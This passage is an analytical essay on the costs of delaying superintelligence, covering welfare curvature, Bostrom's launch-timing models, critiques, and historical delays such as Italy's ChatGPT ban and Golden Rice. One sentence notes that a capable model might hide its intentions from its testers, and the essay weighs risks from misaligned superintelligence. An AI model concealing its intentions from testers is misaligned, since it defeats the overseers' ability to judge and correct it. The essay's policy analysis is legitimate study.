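With a curvature of 1, welfare is logarithmic: u(c) = 6 + ln(c). Each doubling of consumption adds about 0.69 units, no matter how rich people already are, so welfare has no ceiling. For any curvature μ above 1, extra wealth can add no more than 1 / (μ − 1) units to today's 6.

| Consumption compared with today | Curvature 1 | Curvature 1.25 | Curvature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
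| The same | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 times | 6.69 | 6.64 | 6.5 |
| 10 times | 8.30 | 7.75 | 6.9 |
| 100 times | 10.61 | 8.74 | 6.99 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 10 | 7 |

Jones finds the logarithmic case unappealing because it would justify almost any gamble for unlimited wealth. But a curvature of 2 is above the range of 1 to 1.5 that Freeman and Groom consider most likely for the UK. At their value of 1.25, a year's delay of unlimited wealth could cost each person up to four years' present consumption, compared with one year's at a curvature of 2. Anyone who quotes the one-year figure should mention that it depends on a fairly high curvature.

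Curvature also matters for less extreme forecasts. Suppose AI would make consumption grow by 10 percent a year forever, and a slowdown keeps consumption at today's level for one year before that growth begins. With a curvature of 2 and a pure time preference of 0.5 percent, each person loses about 0.95 units in total. With logarithmic utility and the same time preference, each person loses about 0.1 units in every later year from being a year behind. After discounting, these losses add up to 20 units, about 21 times as much.

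Growth of 10 percent can't continue forever, so the true gap is probably smaller. But over the next few decades, for an analyst who expects fast growth, the choice of curvature could easily change the answer more than the choice among official discount rates.

### What the calibration leaves out

Jones's figures are for an average American, but much of the harm from delay could fall on poorer people. With a curvature of 2, someone who consumes a quarter as much has a yearly welfare of 3. If AI would have made that person rich too, they would lose 4 units of welfare from a year's delay, four times the average American's loss. This supports Krier's worry about persistent poverty, but only if AI's wealth would have reached the poor.

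The function fails for people who are poorer still. Below a seventh of average US consumption, or about $5,700 a year, u(c) is negative, which would mean that life is worse than death. Many people live on less than that and clearly want to go on living, so an estimate for the whole world needs a different function at low incomes.

Nobody has observed how people with unlimited wealth value life. The estimates come from people with today's incomes buying today's goods, so the ceiling might be higher than 7 if AI led to experiences that no amount of money can buy now. The calibration also leaves out the benefit of a larger population. In *'The AI Dilemma'*, welfare grows in proportion to the number of people, with no ceiling, but this counts as a gain only for those who think it good to create additional happy people.

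The most important omission is longer life. If a year of life at today's standard is worth 6 units and unlimited wealth would add 1 more, two extra months of life are worth as much as that addition. In Jones's second model, AI halves the yearly death rate from 1 to 0.5 percent, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Without discounting, a 100-year life at today's standard is worth 600 units. Unlimited wealth raises that to 700, and doubling the lifespan as well raises it to 1,400.

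## Count the people who die before the benefits arrive

Most people who wait a year for greater wealth still live to enjoy it. Those who die during that year get neither the wealth nor the treatment that might have kept them alive. The same delay can therefore postpone benefits for humanity as a whole while particular people lose them permanently.

### Two ways to count one delay

Suppose a clinic will save 100 people a year from a fatal disease for a century. If it opens a year late and closes a year late, it still saves 10,000 people. An analyst who adds up everyone's welfare without discounting finds no loss, because the clinic saves 100 other people in the extra year. On a person-affecting view, the loss is 100 lives. The people who die in the first year are alive today, while those saved in the extra year don't exist yet, so their gain doesn't count.

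A policy as large as an AI pause changes where people work and whom they meet, so after a few decades most of the children born would be different people than would have been born without it. In practice, the count therefore mostly covers people already alive.

For those people, mortality works like a discount rate. If a share m of them dies each year, only exp(−mD) of them are left after D years to receive a late benefit. Adding the ordinary discount rate r, the share of the benefit's value lost in a shift of D years is

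1 − exp(−(m + r)D).

With a death rate m of 2.5 percent and a discount rate r of zero, a one-year delay loses 2.5 percent of the value, rising to 5.4 percent if r is 3 percent. So an analyst who rejects pure time preference but counts only existing people still has to give later benefits less weight. The discount rate shouldn't include people's fear of dying before they can enjoy a benefit, since m already covers it.

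### From 40 years to 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) uses this kind of count to ask when people alive today should want superintelligence to arrive. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In this analogy, ageing is the main disease, and waiting for a better surgeon is also dangerous.

Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left, which is roughly world life expectancy at birth (73 years) minus the median age (a little over 30). If it is launched, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent. At that rate, people would live another 1 / 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average.

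If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x is below 97.1 percent. More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ the quality of a year of life before and after. The launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁) / (q₁ × m₀).

The result depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If they had only 60 years left with superintelligence, compared with 40 without it, the tolerable risk would drop to 33.3 percent. It would be 66.7 percent if all 60 years were also twice as good as life today, and 93.3 percent if they were ten times as good.

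Here x is the risk of extinction, which may differ from the risk that developers lose control of the system. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence, one with goals its makers didn't intend, might leave some or all people alive. But in the model, death is the worst possible outcome. If a failed launch could leave people in permanent servitude or pain, the tolerable risk would be lower.

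### How long to wait

People can also launch AI later, after more safety research. In the timing model, waiting lowers the risk of catastrophe, but about one fortieth of the people alive at the start die each year.

Suppose the risk of a failed launch is 50 percent today and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting one year lowers the risk by 5 percentage points. During that year 2.5 percent of people die, but half of them would have died in a failed launch anyway, so waiting deprives only about 1.25 percent of people of a long life. The first year of waiting is therefore worthwhile. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and more of those who die waiting would have survived a launch. After 9.4 years, when the risk is 18.6 percent, the gain from waiting longer equals the loss. By then 21 percent of the people alive at the start have died.

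Let p₀ be the risk today and s the continuous rate at which it falls, which is 0.105 for a fall of a tenth a year. Expected remaining life with a launch after t years is

(1 − exp(−m₀t)) / m₀ + exp(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀ × exp(−st)) / m₁.

The first term is the time people can expect to live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of surviving the wait by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. With a discount rate r, the best waiting time is

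t = (1/s) × ln(p₀ × (m₀ + r + s) / (m₀ − m₁)),

or zero if the expression inside the logarithm is 1 or less. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Risk today | Yearly fall in risk | Best wait, no discounting | Best wait, 3 percent discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | None | None | Never launch |
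| 50% | 1% | None | 29.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 95% | 1% | 31.4 years | 92.9 years |

(For the 95 percent case without discounting, the paper prints 14.3 years, but its formula gives 31.4.)

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour a fairly early launch, because either the risk is soon low or waiting does little to reduce it. The longest waits come when the risk is very high and falls slowly.

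The model assumes that the death rate never rises with age, so a tenth of today's population would still be alive after a 93-year wait. In reality, only some of today's children would live that long. For nearly everyone else alive today, choosing that wait would in effect mean choosing never to have superintelligence, although later generations would get it.

*Astronomical Waste* argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. If only existing people count and the risk is already low, the same reduction is worth a delay of only about five months, because deaths among today's population, at 2.5 percent a year, would offset the gain in that time.

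### Why discounting can work in either direction

In the table, discounting never shortens the wait, because most of the years a successful launch adds are centuries away, while a failed launch takes away the next few decades. At a 3 percent discount rate, the 1,400 years are worth as much as 33 undiscounted years, and the 40 years are worth 18. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest tolerable risk therefore falls from 97 percent to 44 percent. At a constant risk of 50 percent, the best choice in the model is thus never to launch.

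This changes if life after the launch is also much better. People who wait then miss improvements they could have had soon, which matters more to an impatient person. For a risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, Bostrom finds these waiting times:

| Discount rate | Later life as good as today's | Later life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10.4 years | 7.7 years |
| 3% | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
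| 5% | 12.5 years | 5.7 years |

Impatience can favour a longer wait when life would be better after launch. If the risk is 80 percent and falls by only 0.1 percent a year, raising the discount rate from 1.5 to 5 percent lengthens the wait from 20 to 203 years, even if life afterwards is twice as good. Because progress is so slow, launching remains very dangerous for generations, and a high discount rate makes the distant reward too small to justify the danger.

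Better living conditions also can't justify every risk, because people want to survive to enjoy them. At a discount rate of 3 percent and with risk falling by a tenth a year, it is best to wait if the risk is above 34 percent, however good life would be afterwards.

Bostrom then assumes that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it. Using a curvature of 0.26, based on studies of how people value longer life, he calculates a wait of 8.4 years instead of 6.7 at the 3 percent discount rate. After that wait, the launch would still have a 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

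### Rapid safety gains once the system exists

Safety research may speed up once researchers have a finished system to study. They could test its behaviour under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom therefore separates the time before superintelligence exists from a pause between building it and deploying it widely.

In one of his scenarios, the system already exists. During a pause, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the five years after that, and 2 percent a year from then on. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5 percent, 1.3 years if it starts at 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 percent or more. The 1.3-year pause lowers a 50 percent risk to 26 percent.

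These pauses all end exactly when one of the assumed periods of faster progress ends. So the scenario supports waiting while safety improves quickly, but it can't show that 1.3 years would be enough for a real system. If the period of faster progress lasted five years, the recommended pause could be several times as long.

The same assumption gives a reason to build the system sooner. If the system is five years away, safety improves by 5 percent a year until then, and today's risk is 20 percent, the best plan would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years earlier than it would otherwise have arrived. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". But in the model, the only harm from rushing is losing the safety research that people would have done in the skipped years. If rushing also made developers careless, or left nobody able to enforce the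 pause, the plan could be much worse than a slower approach.

Bostrom also adds safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. The best policy is then a rule for responding to the results instead of a fixed date. These tests are crude, and across his eight scenarios they raise expected welfare by at most 3.6 percent.

### Does a year's delay cost 62 million lives?

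About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year. Delaying superintelligence by a year would cause that many additional deaths only if superintelligence stopped nearly all deaths as soon as it arrived.

Even in Bostrom's optimistic model, 1 in 1,400 people would still die each year. That is about 6 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion people, so the delay would lead to at most 56 million additional deaths. New treatments would also take time to reach patients. Bostrom doubts that systems just short of superintelligence would cut deaths quickly, because of clinical trials and the time it takes to supply the whole world, yet in his main model the death rate falls at the moment of launch.

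Suppose instead that the number of lives saved rises evenly from zero to 56 million a year over ten years. A one-year delay causes about 25 million extra deaths in the first five years after the original arrival date, and the total reaches 56 million after eleven years. A slow rollout therefore spreads the deaths over a decade but doesn't reduce the total. The total is smaller if AI ends up preventing fewer deaths, if only part of the delay reaches patients, or if other medical research would have prevented some of the same deaths. If AI eventually prevented a tenth of all deaths, a one-year delay would cause about 6 million extra deaths.

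A count of deaths also leaves out how much life each person loses. If superintelligence would have given the 62 million another 20 years each, they lose 1.2 billion years of life in total. If it would have given them 1,400 years each, they lose 87 billion, which is seventy times as much for the same number of deaths.

The timing model also predicts too many early deaths. Its death rate of one fortieth a year would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, whereas the actual number is 62 million, about 0.75 percent of the world's population. The model gets the average remaining lifetime right, but most people alive today are fairly young, and most of their deaths are decades away.

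Using 0.75 percent in the formula, without discounting, makes the best wait much longer. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 20 years instead of 9.4. If the risk starts at 20 percent, it is 11 years instead of 8 months. These waits are somewhat too long, since people alive today will die at higher rates as they age, but the right answers should lie between the two sets. Bostrom's short waits, especially at moderate risk, therefore depend partly on a simplification that exaggerates deaths in the near future.

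### Killing most people to extend the lives of a few

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the risk in his models can stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to killing 97 percent of people for certain, about 8 billion, so that the other 250 million can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have descendants.

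Bostrom replies to this objection that the 97 percent figure marks only the point at which a launch stops raising life expectancy, and isn't meant as an acceptable risk. The later models add considerations that the first leaves out. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing a random group of people and allowing technology to advance, even if the expected outcomes match. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance still leaves some people dead and others with very long lives, which matters to those who object to unequal outcomes.

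The reply deals with the 97 percent figure, but the objection also applies to the later models. In one of them, the best choice is to launch at a 21 percent risk. The corresponding deal would kill about 1.7 billion people to give the others long lives, and most people would surely reject that too. The comparison suggests that very few people would judge such a decision by life expectancy alone, though it doesn't refute the arithmetic.

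### Children, future generations and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that the paper's calculation leaves out future generations, whom he cares about, and that most people's preferences go well beyond their own future well-being. He guesses that people, if asked, would reject even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. Häggström, who gives his age as 58, would himself gain more from an early launch than most younger people would, yet he finds the idea abhorrent.

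Häggström also notes that the paper never mentions consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before developers take such a step. This matters for Bostrom's surgery analogy, because a surgeon who believes an operation would help still needs the patient's consent.

Bostrom considers people's concern for their families. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while a grandson may want an earlier one for his grandmother's, and Bostrom expects these wishes roughly to cancel out. But his argument covers only concern for people already alive. Many people also want humanity to continue after their death, and nobody has an opposite wish to balance this one.

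Replying to critics, Bostrom agrees that people have such preferences, but says they belong in a separate analysis that includes future generations. He doesn't consider the person-affecting view the whole truth about ethics, and thinks it may be one part of a more complex view. He adds that governments spend far more on current citizens than on people in the distant future. That is true, but someone can care much less about future people than about their own family and still care a lot whether humanity survives.

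Even a modest concern for future generations can justify waiting about twice as long. If launching AI now carries a 50 percent risk of extinction, and that risk falls by a tenth each year, launching after 9.4 years gives people the longest expected life, about 910 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, which would lower the risk of extinction at launch from 19 percent to 6 percent.

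Häggström's harshest charge is that the paper is a "motte-and-bailey", in which an author promotes a bold claim and retreats to a safer one when challenged. The bold claim would be that the world should hurry, and the safer one that hurrying follows from certain assumptions. The paper does say that its analysis supports no particular policy by itself. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) repeated the paper's abstract, which mentions the person-affecting stance but not that this stance leaves out people's wish for humanity to continue. A reader could easily remember the surgery comparison and the slogan but forget the assumptions behind them.

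### Longer lives without superintelligence

Bostrom accepts that waiting much longer to launch superintelligence could be justified if medicine could slow ageing some other way. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they could expect a 50-year wait to carry about the same risk of death as a wait of less than ten years does now.

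He also models a case in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 once the system exists, before anyone deploys it. In the scenario with an existing system and a starting risk of 50 percent, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate, and to 14.9 years at 1.5 percent.

But the paper doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and its main results leave out the possibility. Even a 10 percent chance that people could live 1,400 years without superintelligence would raise their life expectancy without it from 40 to 176 years and lower the tolerable risk from 97 to 87 percent. A 50 percent chance would lower the tolerable risk to 49 percent.

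Bostrom points out that longevity research has made slow progress, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He takes this as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible. It is also a reason to exempt medical AI from a slowdown where possible. Some critics suggest preserving people's brains after death in the hope that later technology could revive them. If that worked, dying during a delay would not mean losing everything, but Bostrom notes that hardly anyone signs up for it.

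### Old and young

Even if people have 40 years left on average, the number varies widely with age. Suppose a 40-year-old has a 0.2 percent chance of dying within a year and that chance doubles every eight years, roughly as in rich countries. The rule from the timing model then gives very different answers by age if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, with no discounting.

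| Age | Chance of dying within a year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.2% | 18 years |
| 65 | 1.7% | 7 years |
| 85 | 9.9% | 3 months |

A ten-year delay could therefore be too short for a 40-year-old woman and far too long for her grandmother. The oldest people would lose less from a delay if the rollout were slow. If treatments reached patients ten years after the launch, an 85-year-old would have only about a one in five chance of living to receive them, even without a delay. Delaying the launch by a year would lower that chance by about 5 percentage points, compared with 10 points if treatments reached patients immediately at launch.

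Bostrom argues that people who are poor or ill should also generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain. So giving extra weight to the worst-off favours less delay. But this assumes the treatments would reach them, and in his models everyone gets the same long life. If only the rich could afford the treatments at first, the poor would share the risk of an early launch and might die before they could benefit.

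Someone who thinks that about 70 years make a full life, and that further years add little, would reach the opposite conclusion. The best wait would be much longer, because the old would have little to gain from haste and the young could lose the decades that matter most. Bostrom rejects this view, partly because old age seems unattractive mainly when it brings illness and loneliness. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

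These differences also affect how long a delay lasts in practice. If the people in charge are always fairly healthy and not very old, waiting another few decades may suit them. After those decades, a new group of healthy, middle-aged people will have replaced them, with its own reasons to wait. Bostrom thinks competition between developers would probably prevent endless postponement, but he worries more about a single dominant developer or an international body with wide discretion. Under such a body, people could choose one delay after another, each time expecting only to postpone the benefits, and end up forgoing them permanently.

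## Check the assumption against past delays and halts

An analyst who assumes a catch-up, a shift or a level loss is predicting what will happen after a slowdown ends. Past delays are the best evidence for this, but their headline figures are less informative than they look, because most researchers who estimated the loss from a delay assumed a path for the later benefits and calculated the loss from it. Hardly any checked afterwards whether the technology had caught up. For each case, it helps to ask what the delay held up, how the researchers measured the loss, and how much of the result they observed rather than assumed.

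### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns. OpenAI addressed the concerns, and Italians regained access four weeks later. Because the ban was sudden and covered only one country, economists could compare Italian programmers with those elsewhere in Europe. They used records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

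Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied Italy's ChatGPT ban using data on more than 8,000 professional GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Among Italian users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of a program on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points, from a usual 2.4 percent, in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Their overall activity didn't change measurably. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought programmers had probably spent the time getting round the ban, since Italians were searching more for tools that hide a user's location.

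A year later they replaced that paper, which had reported the 50 percent drop, with a larger one. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covers more than 36,000 users and compares four working days before the ban with four during it. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of output, though Italians resolved fewer bug reports and requests. Less experienced users were about 10 percent more likely to produce something in the first two working days of the ban, and project owners accepted more of their changes. ChatGPT may have been giving beginners faulty code that they couldn't correct, or it may have distracted them.

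A few days of data can't show much about recovery. In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the four-week ban until four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian output was 6.4 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. Programmers also took up 8.4 percent fewer new programming languages, although the evidence for that is weaker. After the ban, output was 0.7 percent below its old level, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

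That looks like a catch-up, in which programmers lost about a quarter of a week's output (four weeks at 6.4 percent) and then carried on as before. But the estimate for the weeks after the ban has a wide margin of error, from nearly 6 percent below the old level to more than 4 percent above it. A lasting loss of 5 percent is therefore possible, and over many years it would add up to far more output than programmers lost during the ban.

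Beginners may have recovered more slowly. Their output fell by 15.2 percent during the ban, and Bonabi and colleagues say it had not fully recovered four weeks later. But they also report that by then no group's output differed significantly from its level before the ban, so the evidence for lasting harm is weak. The fall also conflicts with the finding that beginners did more without ChatGPT. The two teams counted different activities over different periods. They also disagree about whether Italians could switch to rival chatbots. Kreitmeir and Raschky say Claude and Bard were still accessible, while Bonabi and colleagues say neither was yet available in Europe.

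Even with precise estimates, Italy's ban would be a poor guide to a slowdown in frontier AI development. The ban took away a finished product that OpenAI kept running elsewhere, so Italians got it back as soon as the ban ended. After a worldwide halt to training, no better model would be ready to release.

### Ten years without Golden Rice

Golden Rice is genetically engineered to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. A lack of vitamin A blinds 250,000 to 500,000 children a year, and more than half of them die within a year of losing their sight. Scientists had a prototype of the rice in 1999.

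Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated what India lost by not growing it. They used the more pessimistic of two earlier forecasts of its health benefits. They assumed that farmers could have started in 2002, that the benefits would continue forever, and that the whole stream arrived ten years late. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the delay lowers the present value of the benefits from 5.57 million to 4.14 million years of healthy life. The loss of 1.42 million is what the shift formula gives:

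5.57 × (1 − exp(−0.02955 × 10)) = 1.42 million.

The continuous rate of 2.955 percent is equivalent to 3 percent a year. Without discounting, the loss is 2.04 million, or about 204,000 a year for ten years.

The only part of this estimate that anyone had observed was that no country had approved Golden Rice. Wesseler and Zilberman describe the 1.4 million life years as lost over the past decade, but in their model the seed spreads gradually, so some of the loss falls after 2012. Fewer farmers would be growing the rice then than if India had started on time. That later loss would be smaller if farmers took up the rice faster after a late start, as they might have done because scientists had meanwhile developed varieties with more beta-carotene.

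The result also depends on when the benefits are assumed to end. The earlier study that supplied the benefit figures counted 30 years of benefits, not an endless stream. If steady benefits lasted 30 years from whenever farmers started, the discounted loss from a ten-year delay would be about 840,000 years of healthy life.

Critics objected that no rice variety was ready for farmers in 2002. Wesseler and Zilberman (2016) replied in *Golden Rice* that they had relied on what experienced breeders expected at the time, and that regulation had slowed development as well as approval. That is plausible, but it means the default path is a forecast. If the rice would not have been ready until 2008 even under light regulation, the regulatory delay up to 2012 would be four years and the loss about 520,000 years of healthy life, a little over a third of the published figure.

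Other critics said that vitamin supplements and better diets could solve the problem. Wesseler and Zilberman accept that Golden Rice would be unnecessary if affordable alternatives worked everywhere, but point out that the deficiency persists in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. Analysts of AI face a similar question about whether ordinary research would also find the cures that AI might find.

Their paper estimates that India's delay of Golden Rice reduced net benefits by $707 million, with a year of healthy life valued at only $500. The paper's larger figure, $1.7 billion, is a separate estimate of the smallest extra cost that India's government must have seen in Golden Rice for waiting to make sense, if the model is right.

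The ten-year delay was also an assumption, and it turned out to be too short. By 2016, Indian regulators were not even considering the rice. A 14-year delay raises the loss to 1.89 million years of healthy life, and if Indian farmers never grow the rice, the loss is the full 5.57 million. A delay can therefore be extended year after year until the benefit is permanently lost, even if no one decides to give it up.

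Approval may not end the delay either. The Philippines issued a permit for commercial growing in July 2021, but the Court of Appeals revoked it in April 2024, according to PhilRice, the government institute that develops the rice there. PhilRice asked the Supreme Court to reverse the ruling, and the court was still reviewing the case in December 2025. That month, Manila Bulletin's *Philippines genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reported a US Department of Agriculture warning that the country could lose critical progress.

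Golden Rice resembles an AI product stuck in an open-ended approval process. But the poor children who would gain most from it have little influence over courts and ministries. AI companies and their customers have far more, so there would probably be more pressure to lift a general halt to AI. A single AI-designed drug for a disease of the poor might still be delayed as long as Golden Rice has been.

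### Faster drug reviews and late mobile phones

The effects of speeding up drug approval are evidence about the effects of delay. Under the US Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, drug companies pay fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return aims to decide on most new drugs within six to ten months. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had been worth $14 billion to $31 billion to patients and companies. If a year of life is valued at $100,000, that is equivalent to 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated the harm from drugs that the FDA later withdrew at no more than 55,600 years of life.

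Their figure for the harm relied on voluntary reports of side effects from patients, doctors and companies, and many side effects go unreported. It included 1,349 deaths attributed to the painkiller Vioxx. Medical records from California imply that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 heart attacks nationwide, 44 percent of them fatal, which would mean at least 38,720 deaths. If each victim lost 16 years, Vioxx cut over 600,000 years of life, about twice the highest estimate of the years gained from faster reviews.

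But counting the deaths from Vioxx reverses the result only if slower reviewers would have rejected the drug, and nobody knows whether they would have. If they had approved it six months later, the faster process would be responsible only for the deaths caused by six extra months of sales. The gain from faster review also depends on what would have happened under slower review, which nobody observed.

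Delaying a drug's approval is most like holding back a finished AI model. Patients start to benefit soon after approval because the drug already exists. A calculation based on drugs under review can't show whether approving them sooner also helps researchers develop later drugs sooner. Each AI model helps to build the next, so the delay to later models could be the larger part of the loss.

Mobile phones are a better example of a full recovery. US commercial service began in 1983, after more than a decade of regulatory proceedings and four years after Japan's. The economist Jerry Hausman estimated the loss from the late approval of mobile phones and voice mail by estimating how much customers gained from each service once they could buy it, then assuming they had missed similar gains during the years of delay. This method can overstate the loss, because a phone sold in the mid-1970s would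 have been worse and more expensive than the later phones he studied.

That delay would be hard to detect in phones today. Americans eventually caught up, but those who went without during the 1970s permanently missed the benefits of having the technology in those years. Engineers in other countries kept improving it while US regulators deliberated. A halt to AI in one country might end the same way, but during a worldwide halt no country would be making progress for the others to catch up with.

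### Nuclear power and lost learning

Builders of a new technology often get better at building it with practice, so a pause in construction can make later units more expensive than they would have been. Peter Lang applied this idea to nuclear power by comparing the reactors the world built with those it might have built if costs and construction had followed their early trends until 2015. The gap between the two grows every year, as in a growth loss, and the forgone benefits are very large.

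The size of the gap depends on how long the early improvement would have lasted. If the cost of a reactor fell by 20 percent each time the total capacity ever built worldwide doubled, five more doublings would have reduced the cost to a third of its starting level (0.8^5 = 0.33). If the improvement had stopped after one doubling, the cost would have fallen only to 80 percent. We can't observe which would have happened, because those reactors were never built. France kept building through the 1980s and its costs still rose, though by less than in the United States, which suggests that continued construction would not have been enough by itself to lower costs.

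The AI field may lose less knowledge in a halt than the nuclear industry did. Much of the knowledge needed to build reactors is held by welders, suppliers and project managers, who find other work when orders stop. AI researchers also have a lot of unwritten experience, but code, trained models and published papers survive as files. A company could probably restart AI training after five years more easily than it could restart reactor construction. After thirty years, though, few of the original researchers would be left to help.

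The five cases correspond to different policies, so an analyst should choose the comparison only after deciding what the slowdown would hold up.

| Case | Later path of benefits | Closest AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | Observed for four weeks | A ban on using existing models |
| Golden Rice in India | Assumed to be a ten-year shift | An approval process with no deadline |
| US drug reviews | Estimated for the drugs under review | A regulator who holds back finished models |
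| US mobile phones | Observed after launch, with gains in the missing years inferred | A halt in one country |
| Nuclear power | Assumed to follow the early trend | A long halt to frontier development |

None of these past delays and halts combines a worldwide halt, a fast-moving technology and a planned restart. They can show that progress sometimes catches up after a delay and sometimes stays behind, but not how likely each outcome would be for AI.

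### How a short halt could become permanent

In 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful models for at least six months. Some critics worried less about those six months than about what a government might do next. It might extend a halt that it meant to be short, make the rules so strict that nobody could afford to comply, or ban advanced AI outright, as many countries have banned human cloning.

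Germany is the usual example of a temporary halt that was extended. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in March 2011, the government shut its oldest reactors for three months. That summer parliament voted to close all the country's reactors, and the last ones shut down in 2023. In the United States, companies can legally build reactors, yet nuclear capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly because regulators could keep adding requirements. Nuclear weapons testing followed a similar course. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended tests in 1958, and a 1963 treaty banned all but underground tests.

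There are also reasons to expect a halt in AI to last. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe, especially if it might hide its intentions from its testers. If a government promises to lift the halt once companies prove their models are safe, the halt continues by default. People who want it to continue for other reasons, such as workers who fear for their jobs, would then only have to defend the existing law.

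Growth in computing power during a halt helps benefits catch up afterward, but it also makes the restart more abrupt the longer the halt lasts. Officials who were nervous about gradual progress would probably be even more nervous about a sudden jump, and might prefer to extend the halt for another year. An analyst who expects accumulated computing power to bring a quick catch-up should therefore also allow for a higher chance that officials won't allow it.

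The historical examples have weaknesses as evidence. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and the government that ordered the three-month halt in 2011 had extended the life of the reactors only a few months before Fukushima. The halt therefore largely revived an old plan. High building costs and slow growth in electricity demand also discouraged American companies from ordering reactors. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear weapons tests in 1961, and the United States soon followed, so the first halt on testing collapsed before the treaty replaced it. After the treaty, both countries kept developing weapons by testing underground.

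Other halts ended fairly quickly. In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined genes from different organisms. They resumed after agreeing on safety rules at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California. In 2014, the US government stopped funding certain experiments that could make viruses more dangerous. It resumed funding in 2017 with a new review process, but an executive order paused funding for dangerous work of this kind again in May 2025.

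The share of these cases that became permanent is not a sound estimate of the probability that a pause in AI would, because people choose historical examples for being memorable and the technologies differ greatly. The examples do show that a promise to stop only briefly isn't enough to put that probability at zero.

### Why a halt might not last

Competition would make a long halt hard to maintain. A country that left an international agreement and developed advanced AI could become far richer than those that stayed. Governments have failed to eliminate tax havens, even though a country gains much less from becoming one than it could from developing advanced AI. A halt in the United States alone would delay AI worldwide only until China caught up.

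Enforcement also becomes harder as training gets cheaper. Suppose a rule, such as a restriction on access to chips, makes a dangerous model 1,000 times more expensive to train. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, the cost returns to its old level after about 25 years. If better algorithms also halve the computing needed every nine months, the cost returns to that level in less than six years. A real halt would slow both kinds of progress, so the cost would take longer to fall, but some research could continue on ordinary computers.

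Competition makes a permanent halt less likely, but it offers little protection against one once governments have found a way to suppress that competition. If a halt can survive only with strict worldwide enforcement, any that survives will have inspectors, controls on chips and perhaps widespread surveillance. Those institutions could also stop anyone from restarting the work after the original danger had passed.

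Commercial pressure would also favour resuming AI development. Human cloning had few potential customers, and nobody made much money from testing bombs above ground. AI has paying customers in most industries, and companies with idle chips would lobby hard to use them. The nuclear industry had customers and lobbyists too, but electricity buyers could switch to coal and gas. Customers waiting for more capable AI might have no close substitute, although existing models would still meet many of their needs.

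Some arguments from 2026 concern halts that persist without a law. If investors leave during a pause, as wolajacy expects, companies might still lack the money to continue after the government lifts every restriction. An expiry date would do little about that. Grace would reply that a later society can restart anything valuable enough. The history of mobile phones supports her for technologies that are still in use elsewhere, but nuclear power suggests that restarting can be slow when they are not. Bostrom worries about an international body that keeps choosing one more delay, which could happen without a ban or a loss of investors as long as its officials can comfortably wait.

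It therefore makes sense to estimate the chance of a permanent halt separately for each proposal. A 60-day wait for each new model ends automatically every time, and companies keep selling their existing models in the meantime. A treaty with no end date gives the habits and institutions that could make it permanent much more opportunity to form. Applying the same 5 percent chance to both would ignore most of the difference between them.

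### The expected cost of a halt that may not end

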